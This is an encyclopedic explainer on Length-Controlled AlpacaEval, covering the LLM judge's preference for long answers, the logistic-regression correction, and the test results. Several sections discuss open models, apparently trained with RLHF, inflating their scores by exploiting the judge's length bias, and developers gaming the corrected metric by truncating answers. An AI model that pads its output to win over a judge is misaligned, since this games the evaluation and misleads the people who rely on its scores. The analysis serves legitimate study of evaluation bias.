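# Length-Controlled AlpacaEval and its regression correction for answer length

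## AlpacaEval and its preference for long answers, 2023 to early 2024

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark that ranks chat models, the language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Another language model, the judge, picks the better of two answers to the same request. The method is fast and cheap, but the judge tends to favour longer answers, so a model can climb the ranking by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) proposed a correction in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They use a regression to estimate what each model's score would be if its answers were as long as the ones they are compared with.

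Chat models do open-ended tasks with no answer key, such as writing a cover letter, so someone has to compare their answers. Human comparison is slow and expensive, so AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge. *AlpacaEval*, the project's documentation (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, updated through 2024), gives the price of 1,000 human comparisons as $300 and the time as about ten hours. The project's first GPT-4 judge did the same job for $13.60 in under 25 minutes.

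### How AlpacaEval computes a score

AlpacaEval grew out of work on a small model, Alpaca 7B, which Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford presented in *Alpaca* (2023) in March of that year, along with a public demo. They had made it by training Meta's LLaMA model further on 52,000 instructions with answers. Largely the same people then built AlpacaFarm, a simulator in which language models stand in for human raters, so that researchers can try out training methods without paying crowdworkers.

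Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) combined five existing collections into a fixed test set of 805 instructions for *AlpacaFarm*. The largest share (252) came from Self-Instruct, and the rest came from Open Assistant, Koala, Anthropic's helpfulness data and Vicuna. To see whether the mix resembled real use, they ran 11 systems on it and on 200 instructions that visitors had typed into the Alpaca demo. The systems' win rates on the two sets were closely correlated (R² = 0.97). AlpacaEval reused the 805 instructions with light edits.

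To score a model, the software first collects its answer to every instruction. The baseline, a fixed model that every other model competes against, has already answered them all. The software then puts each pair of answers in random order, because judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, and sends the pair to the judge along with the instruction. The judge's preference counts as 1 if it picks the evaluated model's answer and 0 if it picks the baseline's. Two identical answers count as one half. The average over all instructions is the raw win rate:

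raw win rate = 100 × (sum of the judge's 805 preferences) / 805

A model that matches the baseline word for word therefore gets exactly 50%.

The first version of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. That baseline soon became too easy to beat. GPT-4 won 95.3% of its comparisons and ChatGPT won 86.1%, which left little room for better models to score higher.

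Version 2.0, released on 3 January 2024, made GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) both the baseline and the judge. It also introduced graded preferences. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before choosing one. The new prompt makes the judge name the better answer with a single token, and the software reads the probabilities behind that choice. If the judge puts 70% on the evaluated model's answer, that instruction contributes 0.7, where the old version would have recorded a 1, so a narrow win now counts for less than a clear one. Against the stronger baseline, the leaderboard's GPT-4 entry fell from 95.3% to 23.6% and Alpaca 7B from 26.5% to 2.6%. Li and colleagues say they were surprised that the single-token reply and graded preferences also reduced the judge's length bias.

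### Chatbot Arena and rank correlation

The usual yardstick for a judge's ranking is Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. A visitor types any request and sees two answers, labeled "Model A" and "Model B". According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation, votes with one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and learns the models' names only after voting.

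Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users between April 2023 and January 2024, on more than 50 models. They turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard tool for paired contests. It gives each model a number ξ, chosen so that the probability of model A beating model B comes as close as possible to the votes under the formula

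P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

Two models with equal numbers are evenly matched. Earlier versions of the site used Elo ratings, which come from chess and rest on the same idea. The site later became LMArena, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that it had collected over three million votes.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard". They consider it the largest public human evaluation, but grant that internet users may reward surface features over things that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy (the Arena later introduced a correction for style). Live votes are too expensive and slow for a developer who wants to test ten variants of a model by tomorrow. AlpacaEval is a cheap approximation, useful to the extent that it ranks models as the Arena does.

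The common measure of such agreement is the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). When there are no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose the Arena ranks four models 1, 2, 3, 4 and a benchmark ranks the same models 1, 3, 2, 4. The differences are 0, 1, −1 and 0, so Σd² is 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues preferred this to the ordinary Pearson correlation, which looks for a straight-line relation, because win rates and Arena ratings do not rise together in a straight line. The price is that the sizes of the gaps drop out. Swapping two neighbours that are nearly equal costs as much as swapping two neighbours that are far apart.

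### How strongly the judge favours length

The project's own documentation contains the first evidence of AlpacaEval's preference for long answers. Li and colleagues had four crowd-workers vote on each of about 650 pairs of answers. When one answer was more than 30 characters longer than the other, the GPT-4 judge of version 1.0 chose the longer answer 68% of the time, and the human annotators chose it 64% of the time.

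AlpacaEval's comparison of judges also included one that always picks the longer answer without reading either. It agreed with the human majority 62.2% of the time. A single human, scored against the majority of the other three, agreed 65.7% of the time, and the GPT-4 judge 69.2%. Since a coin flip would get about 50%, counting characters gives more than three quarters of a human rater's advantage over chance. High agreement with these crowd-workers is therefore rather weak evidence that a judge can recognise a good answer.

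The same rule does much worse at ranking models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of only 0.27 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. This comparison covers just nine models, and Li and colleagues warn against relying on it, but it suggests that length can predict individual votes well without reliably showing which model is better.

The strength of the preference also varies with the judge and its prompt. ChatGPT picked the longer answer 59% of the time, and Meta's Llama 3 70B did so 79% of the time. The GPT-4 judge's prompt was adapted from one that produced a rate of 73%, and changes to the wording lowered this to 68%. Li and colleagues' rule of thumb was to choose judges below roughly 70%. A judge at 68% meets that threshold but still favours longer answers more than the human raters did.

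### How much of the preference is error

Length bias in the strict sense is a preference for the longer answer beyond what its quality warrants, and none of these percentages measures it. If longer answers were better in 68% of the pairs, a perfect judge would also pick them 68% of the time. Measuring this bias requires varying length and quality separately.

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, did this on a small scale. They had GPT-4 write answers to 40 general questions in 12 versions, at about 100 or about 50 words, some correct and some with deliberate flaws, and edited the results by hand. Crowd-workers, experts and language models then compared the answers in pairs, and Wu and Aji converted the outcomes into Elo ratings. Three of the 12 versions matter most here:

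| Version of the answer | Crowd-workers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, about 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |

GPT-4 rated the longer answers with errors 110 points above the short correct ones, equivalent to winning about 65% of direct comparisons. Crowd-workers also preferred the longer answers, but less strongly, and experts rated the two about equally. Preferring the longer answers despite their errors is hard to defend as a judgment of quality. However, the judges' prompt included an instruction to consider the level of detail, which encourages a preference for length, and the experts saw only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

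It is difficult to test how answer length alone affects a judge's preference. Researchers can pad an answer without adding information, but *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) points out that padding may also change the text's fluency or style. They can instead compare separate answers of different lengths, but it is hard to make sure that those answers are equally good.

Some of the preference is reasonable, because a longer answer often contains more. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, split what the judge rewards into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they measure by conditional entropy, or roughly how much of the text could not be predicted from the instruction. They asked GPT-4 for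 detailed, ordinary and concise answers to the AlpacaEval instructions and compared each with GPT-4's ordinary answers, using GPT-4 as the judge. Detailed answers did best and concise ones worst. But when they pasted the same answer three times in a row, which triples the length and adds no information, its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details lost by a wide margin.

Much of the judge's apparent preference for length is therefore a preference for content, so a correction that removed every advantage of longer answers would also remove credit for some real quality. However, entropy measures new information whether or not it is useful to the user. A judge that rewards three extra paragraphs of true but unwanted background is still making a mistake, and the experiments by Hu and colleagues do not show how common that mistake is.

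### Why the authors first left length alone

AlpacaEval was first used as a development tool for Alpaca and AlpacaFarm. It corrected for the order of the answers from the beginning but not for their length, because, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues explain, human raters had shown similar biases in the data. This made sense for AlpacaFarm, which was meant to imitate human raters, so correcting for length would have made the imitation worse. In its tests humans preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated raters 64%, and Dubois, Li and colleagues counted the match as a success. Correcting for order did not have the same drawback, since they had found that the preference for whichever answer comes first was specific to the simulated raters.

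This reasoning had a weak point, which AlpacaEval's developers acknowledged in the documentation of the first version. They suspected that the human preference for longer answers came from their annotation process rather than from people in general. Their raters were 16 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, who often seemed to favour style over factual accuracy.

In the earlier AlpacaFarm study, Dubois, Li and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, so that they would be about as long as the other models' answers. In human votes against text-davinci-003, ChatGPT then won 52.9% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained by the researchers won 55.1%. They did not believe their small model was better, and thought the length limit was the likely explanation. On AlpacaEval, without the limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the small model 44%. The limit may not explain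 the whole difference, because the two tests used different judges. AlpacaEval had also raised the maximum length of an answer from 300 tokens to 2,000, so length could affect the results far more.

The *AlpacaEval Leaderboard*, a public website run by Stanford's Tatsu Lab, listed the length of each model's answers beside its win rate. It also carried a caution that the judges may favour longer outputs, but this did not change any model's rank. Length can be a fair stand-in for effort and content as long as nobody is aiming at the score. Once developers tune their models to win on a public leaderboard, they can make answers longer without adding content, and length becomes a weaker sign of quality. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues concluded that AI systems could exploit the judge's bias more than they probably could have exploited human biases.

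On the raw leaderboard of 19 March 2024, the open model Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO won 34.9% of its comparisons with answers averaging 2,616 characters. Its entry used the best of 16 attempts at each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus won 29.0% with an average of 1,388 characters, and GPT-4 won 23.6% with 1,365. These results do not prove that length decided the ranking, because win rates alone cannot separate the effect of an answer's length from that of its merit. By then, users of the leaderboard had begun to propose their own length corrections. One of them, the independent researcher Balázs Galambosi, became a co-author of the paper that introduced the regression.

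## How the regression estimates a win rate at equal length, April 2024

AlpacaEval's developers switched the leaderboard to length-controlled (LC) win rates on 12 March 2024, kept the raw win rates on the website beside them, and published the paper describing the method in April. Nobody can directly observe how a model would score if its answers were as long as the baseline's, because telling it to write more or less might also change the content. Dubois and colleagues estimate how the judge's preference varies with length across the existing answers, and use that to predict the preference at equal length.

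### Direct and indirect effects

Replacing one model with another can change the judge's preference in two ways. The new model may write better answers, and it may write longer ones, which the judge tends to favour. Statisticians call length a mediator here because the choice of model affects length, which in turn affects the judge's preference. The model's effect through length is the indirect effect, and the rest is the direct effect. Dubois and colleagues hypothesise that the direct effect measures the quality of the answers, so they try to keep it and remove the indirect effect.

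*Direct and Indirect Effects* gives a standard example from medicine, in which a birth control pill directly raises the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevents pregnancy, which raises that risk too. Comparing women who take the pill with women who do not might then show little difference in thrombosis. Making the comparison only among women who are not pregnant would reveal the pill's direct harm. The controlled direct effect is how much the outcome changes when the cause changes and the mediator, here pregnancy, stays fixed.

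In AlpacaEval, the controlled direct effect is the change in win rate caused by switching from the baseline to the evaluated model, with the mediator, the difference in length, held at zero. The baseline scores 50% against itself, so a model with an LC win rate of 40% has a controlled direct effect of −10 percentage points.

VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes the traditional way to estimate a direct effect, which is to fit a regression that predicts the outcome (here, preference) from both the cause and the mediator (here, length). The coefficient of the cause is the estimate. It has a causal meaning only under fairly strong assumptions about what else influences length and preference.

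### The regression formula

AlpacaEval uses logistic regression, a type of generalized linear model. It adds up several terms and converts the sum z into a probability:

logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A sum of 0 gives 50%, a sum of 1 gives about 73%, and a sum of −1 gives about 27%. For an evaluated model m, the baseline b and an instruction x, the predicted probability that the judge prefers m's answer is

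P(m preferred on x) = logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

Here d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's answer, and s is the standard deviation of d across instructions.

The model term, θ_m − θ_b, is the difference in general strength between the two models. If it were the only term, the formula would be the Bradley-Terry model that Chatbot Arena uses, with θ in place of ξ.

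The length term is φ × tanh(d / s), where s is the standard deviation of the length difference d, and the coefficient φ sets how strongly the prediction depends on length. The tanh function is S-shaped, equals 0 at 0, and levels off at 1 and −1. It gives 0.76 when an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two, and 0.995 at three. Dubois and colleagues chose this shape because they expect strongly diminishing returns from extra length. Because tanh never exceeds 1, extra length can raise a 50% predicted win rate to at most 71% when φ = 0.9. The formula does not subtract the average of d, so two answers of equal length give a length term of exactly zero.

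The instruction term, (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, accounts for the baseline being better at some tasks than at others (it might be much stronger at coding, for example). The number γ_x describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and a high value means that other models tend to do well against the baseline on that instruction. The coefficient ψ describes how closely a particular model follows that pattern. The regression includes this term because it explains some of the variation in the judge's preferences, which makes the other estimates more precise. The term does not represent another indirect effect, because the evaluated model does not affect how difficult an instruction is for the baseline.

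### Setting the length difference to zero

If both answers have the same length, d is 0, tanh(0) is 0, and the length term disappears. The LC win rate is the average of the remaining predictions over all instructions:

LC win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The baseline's θ and ψ are zero, and the evaluated model has θ = −0.4, φ = 0.9 and ψ = 1. Two instructions have γ = +0.5 and γ = −0.5, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's on both. The instructions come from a larger test in which the length differences vary, since otherwise the standard deviation would be zero. The length term is then 0.9 × 0.762 = 0.685 for each instruction.

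| | γ = +0.5 | γ = −0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with the length term | 0.785 | −0.215 | |
| Predicted preference | 68.7% | 44.7% | 56.7% |
| Sum without the length term | 0.100 | −0.900 | |
| Predicted preference at equal length | 52.5% | 28.9% | 40.7% |

The model seems to beat the baseline, with a predicted raw win rate of 56.7%, but its LC win rate is only 40.7%.

The 16-point difference does not measure exactly how much length helped this model. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that subtracting the controlled direct effect from the total effect gives a meaningful indirect effect only if the cause and the mediator do not interact. Here the cause (the model) and the mediator (answer length) do interact, because φ differs from model to model, so the same extra length helps some models more than others.

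The interaction also makes the result depend on the length at which models are compared. Suppose a second invented model has θ = −0.3, φ = 0.2 and ψ = 1. It is slightly ahead of the first model at equal length, where the sums differ only in θ. If both wrote answers one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the first would be well ahead, because θ and the length term add up to 0.29 for the first and −0.15 for the second. An LC ranking therefore compares models at the baseline's length. Answers from the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, average 2,049 characters, while those from Claude 3 Opus average 1,388, so for a model like Claude 3 Opus the regression estimates how it would do with longer answers than it normally writes.

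Analysts often measure mediation by fitting one regression without the mediator and another with it, then comparing the coefficients. VanderWeele warns that this can mislead in logistic regression when the outcome is common, because adding almost any variable tends to enlarge the other coefficients. AlpacaEval avoids this problem by fitting a single formula that includes length and changing only the length difference.

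The calculation has not changed since 2024. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on a training method, describes fitting a logistic regression that separates quality from length, then predicting the win rate with the length difference set to zero.

### How the coefficients are fitted

The regression uses preferences that the judge has already given, so it needs no new comparisons. The *AlpacaEval* documentation includes a command that computes LC win rates from stored results. The regression estimates three coefficients for each model (θ, φ and ψ) and one for each instruction (γ), so M models and N instructions give 3M + N coefficients and M × N comparisons. With 128 models and 805 instructions, that makes 1,189 coefficients and 103,040 comparisons. The baseline is always the same, so its θ and ψ can drop out of the formula.

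Dubois and colleagues first estimate the instruction values, γ, by fitting one regression to all the models together, with ψ_m − ψ_b fixed at 1 for every model. The formula multiplies ψ by γ, so if ψ were not fixed, doubling every γ and halving every ψ would leave the predictions unchanged, and the data would fit both versions equally well. With the γ values then treated as ordinary inputs, standard software can estimate the remaining coefficients.

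The regression is fitted to one model at a time, using only that model's 805 preferences and the stored γ values, so a new entry on the leaderboard never changes an old score. If all the models were fitted together, each new one would slightly shift the γ values and therefore every other model's score. The drawback is that the stored values gradually go out of date. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that refitting γ would improve the estimate, but do not think it is worth constantly updating the leaderboard.

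Fitting means finding the coefficients whose predictions come closest to the judge's preferences. The measure of closeness is the cross-entropy loss, which in its standard form is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ [ y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q) ]

where y is the judge's preference on an instruction, from 0 to 1, and q is the predicted probability. (The paper prints the loss without the logarithm and the minus sign, apparently by mistake.) If the judge's preference is 0.7, a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. A prediction of 0.6 is nearly as good at 0.63, while 0.2 has a loss of 1.19.

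The average prediction of a logistic regression fitted this way equals the average of the data, apart from small deviations that the penalties described below can cause. The predicted win rate with the length term included therefore stays very close to the raw win rate. The gap between a model's raw and LC scores comes almost entirely from removing the length term rather than from a poor overall fit.

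Dubois and colleagues add an L2 penalty to guard against overfitting, where a regression fits accidents in the data. The penalty is a multiple of the sum of the squared coefficients, and it keeps them small unless the data clearly support larger values. They choose its strength by five-fold cross-validation, the usual method. The software divides the 805 comparisons into five parts of 161, fits the regression on four parts, measures the loss on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been held out once. It then selects the penalty with the lowest average loss. Three coefficients and 805 comparisons per model leave little room for overfitting, so the precaution is mainly for smaller leaderboards. A further weak penalty applies only to φ, to stop developers from gaining points by cutting short the answers on which their model does badly.

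### What φ measures

The software fits each model separately, so φ comes entirely from that model's own answers and does not measure how much the judge favors length in general. After allowing for γ, φ depends on whether the judge liked the model's answers better on instructions where they were much longer than the baseline's than on those where they were about as long or shorter.

Two models with equally long answers can therefore receive very different corrections. In the invented example, lowering φ from 0.9 to 0.2 with answer lengths unchanged reduces the predicted raw win rate from 56.7% to 44.2% and leaves the LC win rate at 40.7%, so the correction shrinks from 16 points to 3.5. The φ values of different models are also in different units, because each model's length differences have their own standard deviation. One standard deviation might be 300 characters for a model that writes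 about as much as the baseline on most instructions, and 1,500 for one that does not.

φ can also be negative. This could happen with a model that rambles when it does not know the answer, so that its longest answers are also its worst. If that model generally writes more than the baseline, removing the length term raises its score.

Letting φ vary makes sense because a strong model's extra paragraphs may add something new, while a weak model's may only repeat earlier ones, and a judge should not value them equally. But a model might also write most on the subjects it knows best, and φ would then be high even if length did not affect the judge's preferences. The estimate also needs both short and long answers from every model, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

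### Why the result still behaves like a win rate

Raw win rates give any model 50% against itself. They are also symmetric, so if model A scores 60% against model B, B scores 40% against A. Dubois and colleagues wanted their correction to preserve both properties, which many simpler corrections do not. For example, suppose A wins 60% of the time with answers twice as long as B's. Dividing each win rate by relative length gives A 60 / 2 = 30% and B 40 / 0.5 = 80%, which add up to 110% instead of 100%.

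When the regression compares a model with itself, θ_m − θ_m, ψ_m − ψ_m and the length difference are all 0. The sum is therefore 0 on every instruction, and the predicted win rate is logistic(0), or 50%.

Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term. The differences in θ and ψ change sign, and so does d. The standard deviation stays the same, and tanh(−u) = −tanh(u), so the length term changes sign too. The whole sum goes from z to −z, and

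logistic(−z) = 1 / (1 + e^z) = 1 − logistic(z)

Each prediction becomes 100% minus its earlier value, and so does the average. In the worked example, the sums at equal length change from 0.1 and −0.9 to −0.1 and 0.9. The baseline's predicted preferences are then 47.5% and 71.1%, and their average is 59.3%, which is 100% minus the earlier 40.7%.

Any other term that is zero for identical answers and changes sign when the models swap places would also preserve these properties. A developer could correct for other biases by adding such terms, for instance the difference in the number of bulleted lists between the two answers.

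### Predicting results against other baselines

The coefficients θ and ψ describe every model relative to the same baseline, so they can also predict contests that never took place. For any two models i and j on the leaderboard, the predicted win rate of i at equal length is

100 × average over x of logistic( (θ_i − θ_j) + (ψ_i − ψ_j) × γ_x )

Suppose the model from the worked example, with θ = −0.4, is compared with another invented model with θ = −1.0 and the same ψ. The instruction term cancels out, and the first model's predicted win rate is logistic(0.6), or 64.6%, although the judge has compared each model only with GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois and colleagues use this method to predict the whole leaderboard with any listed model as the baseline, without any more judge calls.

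These predictions are available only at equal length, where the formula does not need φ. Each φ is specific to a pair of models, so there is none for two models that the judge has never compared. The predictions also assume that the judge is consistent. For any single instruction, the formula puts all the models in one order, so it cannot represent a judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dubois and colleagues present a grid of predicted win rates but do not check it against actual comparisons between the models.

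## What the paper's tests found

Dubois and colleagues tested two things a length correction should do. It should make it harder to raise a score by asking a model for longer answers, and it should bring the ranking closer to human preferences, since a score could ignore length and still be useless. They then tried to game the method.

### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Dubois and colleagues ran six models three times each. One run used the standard prompt. Another added "Answer with as much detail as possible", and the third told the model to "Be as concise as possible while still providing all the necessary information". The win rates, in percent, were:

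| Model | Raw, verbose | Raw, standard | Raw, concise | LC, verbose | LC, standard | LC, concise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.8 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 22.0 | 19.3 | 15.8 |
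| Alpaca 7B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate changes the most, ranging from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one sentence added to its prompt. At the low end, it scores below the verbose versions of Mixtral, Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4. Its LC win rate stays between 41.9% and 51.6%, ahead of the other five models whichever prompt they use.

Length gameability is the standard deviation of a model's three scores divided by their mean. Dubois and colleagues report that the average fell from 25% to 10% with the length correction. The *AlpacaEval* documentation gives about 21% and 6%, and neither source explains the difference. Applying the definition to the six rows above gives 29% and 13%. The exact size of the drop is therefore unclear, but it is more than half in all three cases.

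The improvement looks smaller in percentage points, because LC scores are mostly higher than raw scores and the same movement in points therefore counts as less gameability. Claude 2.1's LC score still ranges from 18.2% to 30.3%, a spread of 12.1 points compared with 15.2 before the correction. The range for GPT-4 (0613) shrinks only from 13.8 points to 12.2, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca 7B widen slightly. Nearly all of the improvement in points comes from GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. A verbose prompt can also still help a model catch up with a competitor. Claude 2.1 is about five points behind GPT-4 (0613) when both use the standard prompt, but matches that GPT-4 score when asked for more detail.

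Hu and colleagues later produced data for a finer version of this test. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions within five different word ranges and scored each set of answers against the model's ordinary ones, which average 364 words.

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
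| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The correction works well up to about 700 words, shrinking a 50-point range in win rates to about 10. Beyond that, the LC win rate drops by 18 points, although the judge still prefers the longest answers two times out of three. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less consistent, which could explain the small fall in the raw win rate but hardly the much larger fall in the LC win rate. A more likely cause is that almost every answer in the last set is far longer than the baseline's. The regression then has few comparisons near equal length, so it cannot easily separate the effect of length from the quality of the model.

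### Length and content change together

Even a score that corrected perfectly for length would probably change a little when a model is prompted to be concise or detailed, because a model that writes less also leaves things out. Hu and colleagues had 25 people who work with language models compare concise and detailed answers with the baseline's. Five of them judged each part of the data.

| Model and prompt | Human win rate | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
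|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7% | 11.1% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1% | 50.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2% | 13.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5% | 42.7% | 38.5% |

The raw win rate is closer to the human one in all six rows, and Hu and colleagues conclude that the LC win rate is a poor guide to human preference. This is somewhat unfair, because the LC win rate is not meant to predict people's choices between a short answer and a long one, which also reflect any length bias people have. But people prefer GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers only 10.8% of the time, so the answers have probably lost something readers wanted, and the LC score of 35.2% does not reflect most of that loss. Someone choosing between a concise and a detailed prompt for a real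 product would do better to look at the raw win rate or ask users.

Shorter answers may also be less accurate. In the tests for *Phare* (2025), a safety benchmark, most models gave more false information when told to be concise. Language models graded the answers and might have marked short ones down, so the researchers checked 100 of the grades by hand. They found three grading errors among the 50 answers with the instruction and three among the 50 without it. The effect can be small, though. In *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), asking models to write as concisely as possible lowered correctness by only 1.7 percentage points on average.

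The gameability that remains after the correction comes from both leftover length bias and real differences in content. The experiment by Dubois and colleagues cannot separate the two because nobody independently rated the quality of the concise and verbose answers.

### Agreement with Chatbot Arena

The paper's best-known result is that the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. It covers the 38 models that appeared on both leaderboards. (The project's documentation gives the earlier figure as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.)

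Both numbers are close to 1, which makes it hard to see how much changed. The Spearman formula can be turned around to give the typical distance between a model's two ranks:

typical displacement = √( (1 − ρ) × (n² − 1) / 6 )

AlpacaEval's ranking already roughly matched Chatbot Arena's, and the length correction raised the Spearman correlation between them from 0.94 to 0.98. For 38 models, this means the root mean square difference between a model's two ranks fell from about 3.8 places to about 2.2, a reduction of a little over 40%. The root mean square gives large differences extra weight.

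With only 38 models, some of the improvement could be luck. Dubois and colleagues used a bootstrap test, which recomputes a result on many random resamplings of the data, and got a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement over raw AlpacaEval. Roughly, a gain this large would turn up about 7% of the time even if the two scores agreed with the Arena equally well. The p-value was 0.06 for the comparison with MT-bench, an older benchmark in which a judge grades answers to 80 two-part questions, but only 34 of its models were also in the Arena. Both values are above 0.05, the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the paper's statement that the correlation "increases significantly" is stronger than the test supports.

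The p-values also don't account for choosing a method after seeing the results. Dubois and colleagues tried several length corrections and compared their correlations with the same Arena ranking. The best of several candidates will tend to look slightly better on the data used to choose it than on new models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) later reported lower correlations over 23 mostly newer models, 0.75 for LC win rates and 0.76 for raw ones.

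Answer length also affected the Arena ranking, and LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the site, later released a version that controls for length and formatting. Closer agreement with the original ranking is consistent with the GPT-4 Turbo judge having favoured length more than Arena voters did and the correction having reduced that difference, but it therefore does not show that the correction removed all length bias.

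### Which models rose and fell

The correction reordered much of the leaderboard of 19 March 2024. Some of the changes were:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4% | 32.7% | +10 |
| Claude 2 | 1,069 | 17.2% | 28.2% | +9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B Chat | 1,549 | 26.5% | 36.6% | +5 |
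| Mistral Medium | 1,500 | 21.9% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM-DPO, best of 16 | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2% | 29.7% | −8 |
| PairRM-Yi-34B-Chat | 2,195 | 31.2% | 28.8% | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 1,774 | 3.5% | 3.0% | −12 |

Before the length correction, GPT-4 (0613) scored 19 points below the Snorkel model. After it, GPT-4 scored 0.2 points higher. Changes in rank are a rough measure of the correction's effect. Mistral Medium gained almost seven points with no net change in rank, because many models write less than the baseline and also gain from the correction. Guanaco 13B fell twelve places after losing half a percentage point, because the weakest models have nearly identical scores.

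Dubois and colleagues point out that proprietary models mostly rose, while the models that fell most were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which teaches a model to produce answers that people prefer. They write that this pattern is consistent with the hypothesis that existing open models had exploited the judge's length bias.

It is also consistent with less deliberate explanations. Hu and colleagues examined 14 public datasets of the kind used in such training and found that the preferred answers were generally longer than the rejected ones, so a developer who had never heard of AlpacaEval could train on this data and end up with a wordier model. They also tested Tülu 2, an open model family, before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO lengthened the answers of all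 three model sizes by roughly 80 words and raised their raw win rates by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points. Against baseline answers of similar length, the gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0 points. The two tests use different baseline answers, so their ratio is only a rough guide, but most of the improvement did not seem to depend on length.

The results also don't divide neatly between open and proprietary models. Qwen1.5 72B Chat, an open model, gained five places, presumably because its answers were fairly short. Showing that developers exploited the benchmark would require knowing how they made their choices, for instance whether they tried several versions of a model and kept the one with the highest AlpacaEval score. Choosing a version this way could favour long answers without anyone intending it, and the leaderboard alone cannot show whether this happened.

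### Two simpler corrections

Dubois and colleagues also compared the regression with two of the corrections that users of the leaderboard had proposed.

The length-balanced win rate is the average, with equal weight, of a model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where its answer is shorter. Suppose a model writes the longer answer on 700 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes the shorter answer on the other 105 and wins 20%. Its raw win rate is 54.8%, but its length-balanced win rate is 40%. The metric is weak when one group is small. If only ten answers were shorter than the baseline's, each verdict on them could move the final score by five points.

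The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions, and an S-shaped logistic curve worked best.

| Method | Correlation with the Arena | Typical displacement in places | Gameability | Gain from truncated answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 3.8 | 26% | 0.0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 2.2 | 10% | 8.5 |
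| Length-normalized | 0.96 | 3.1 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 3.5 | 15% | 40.8 |

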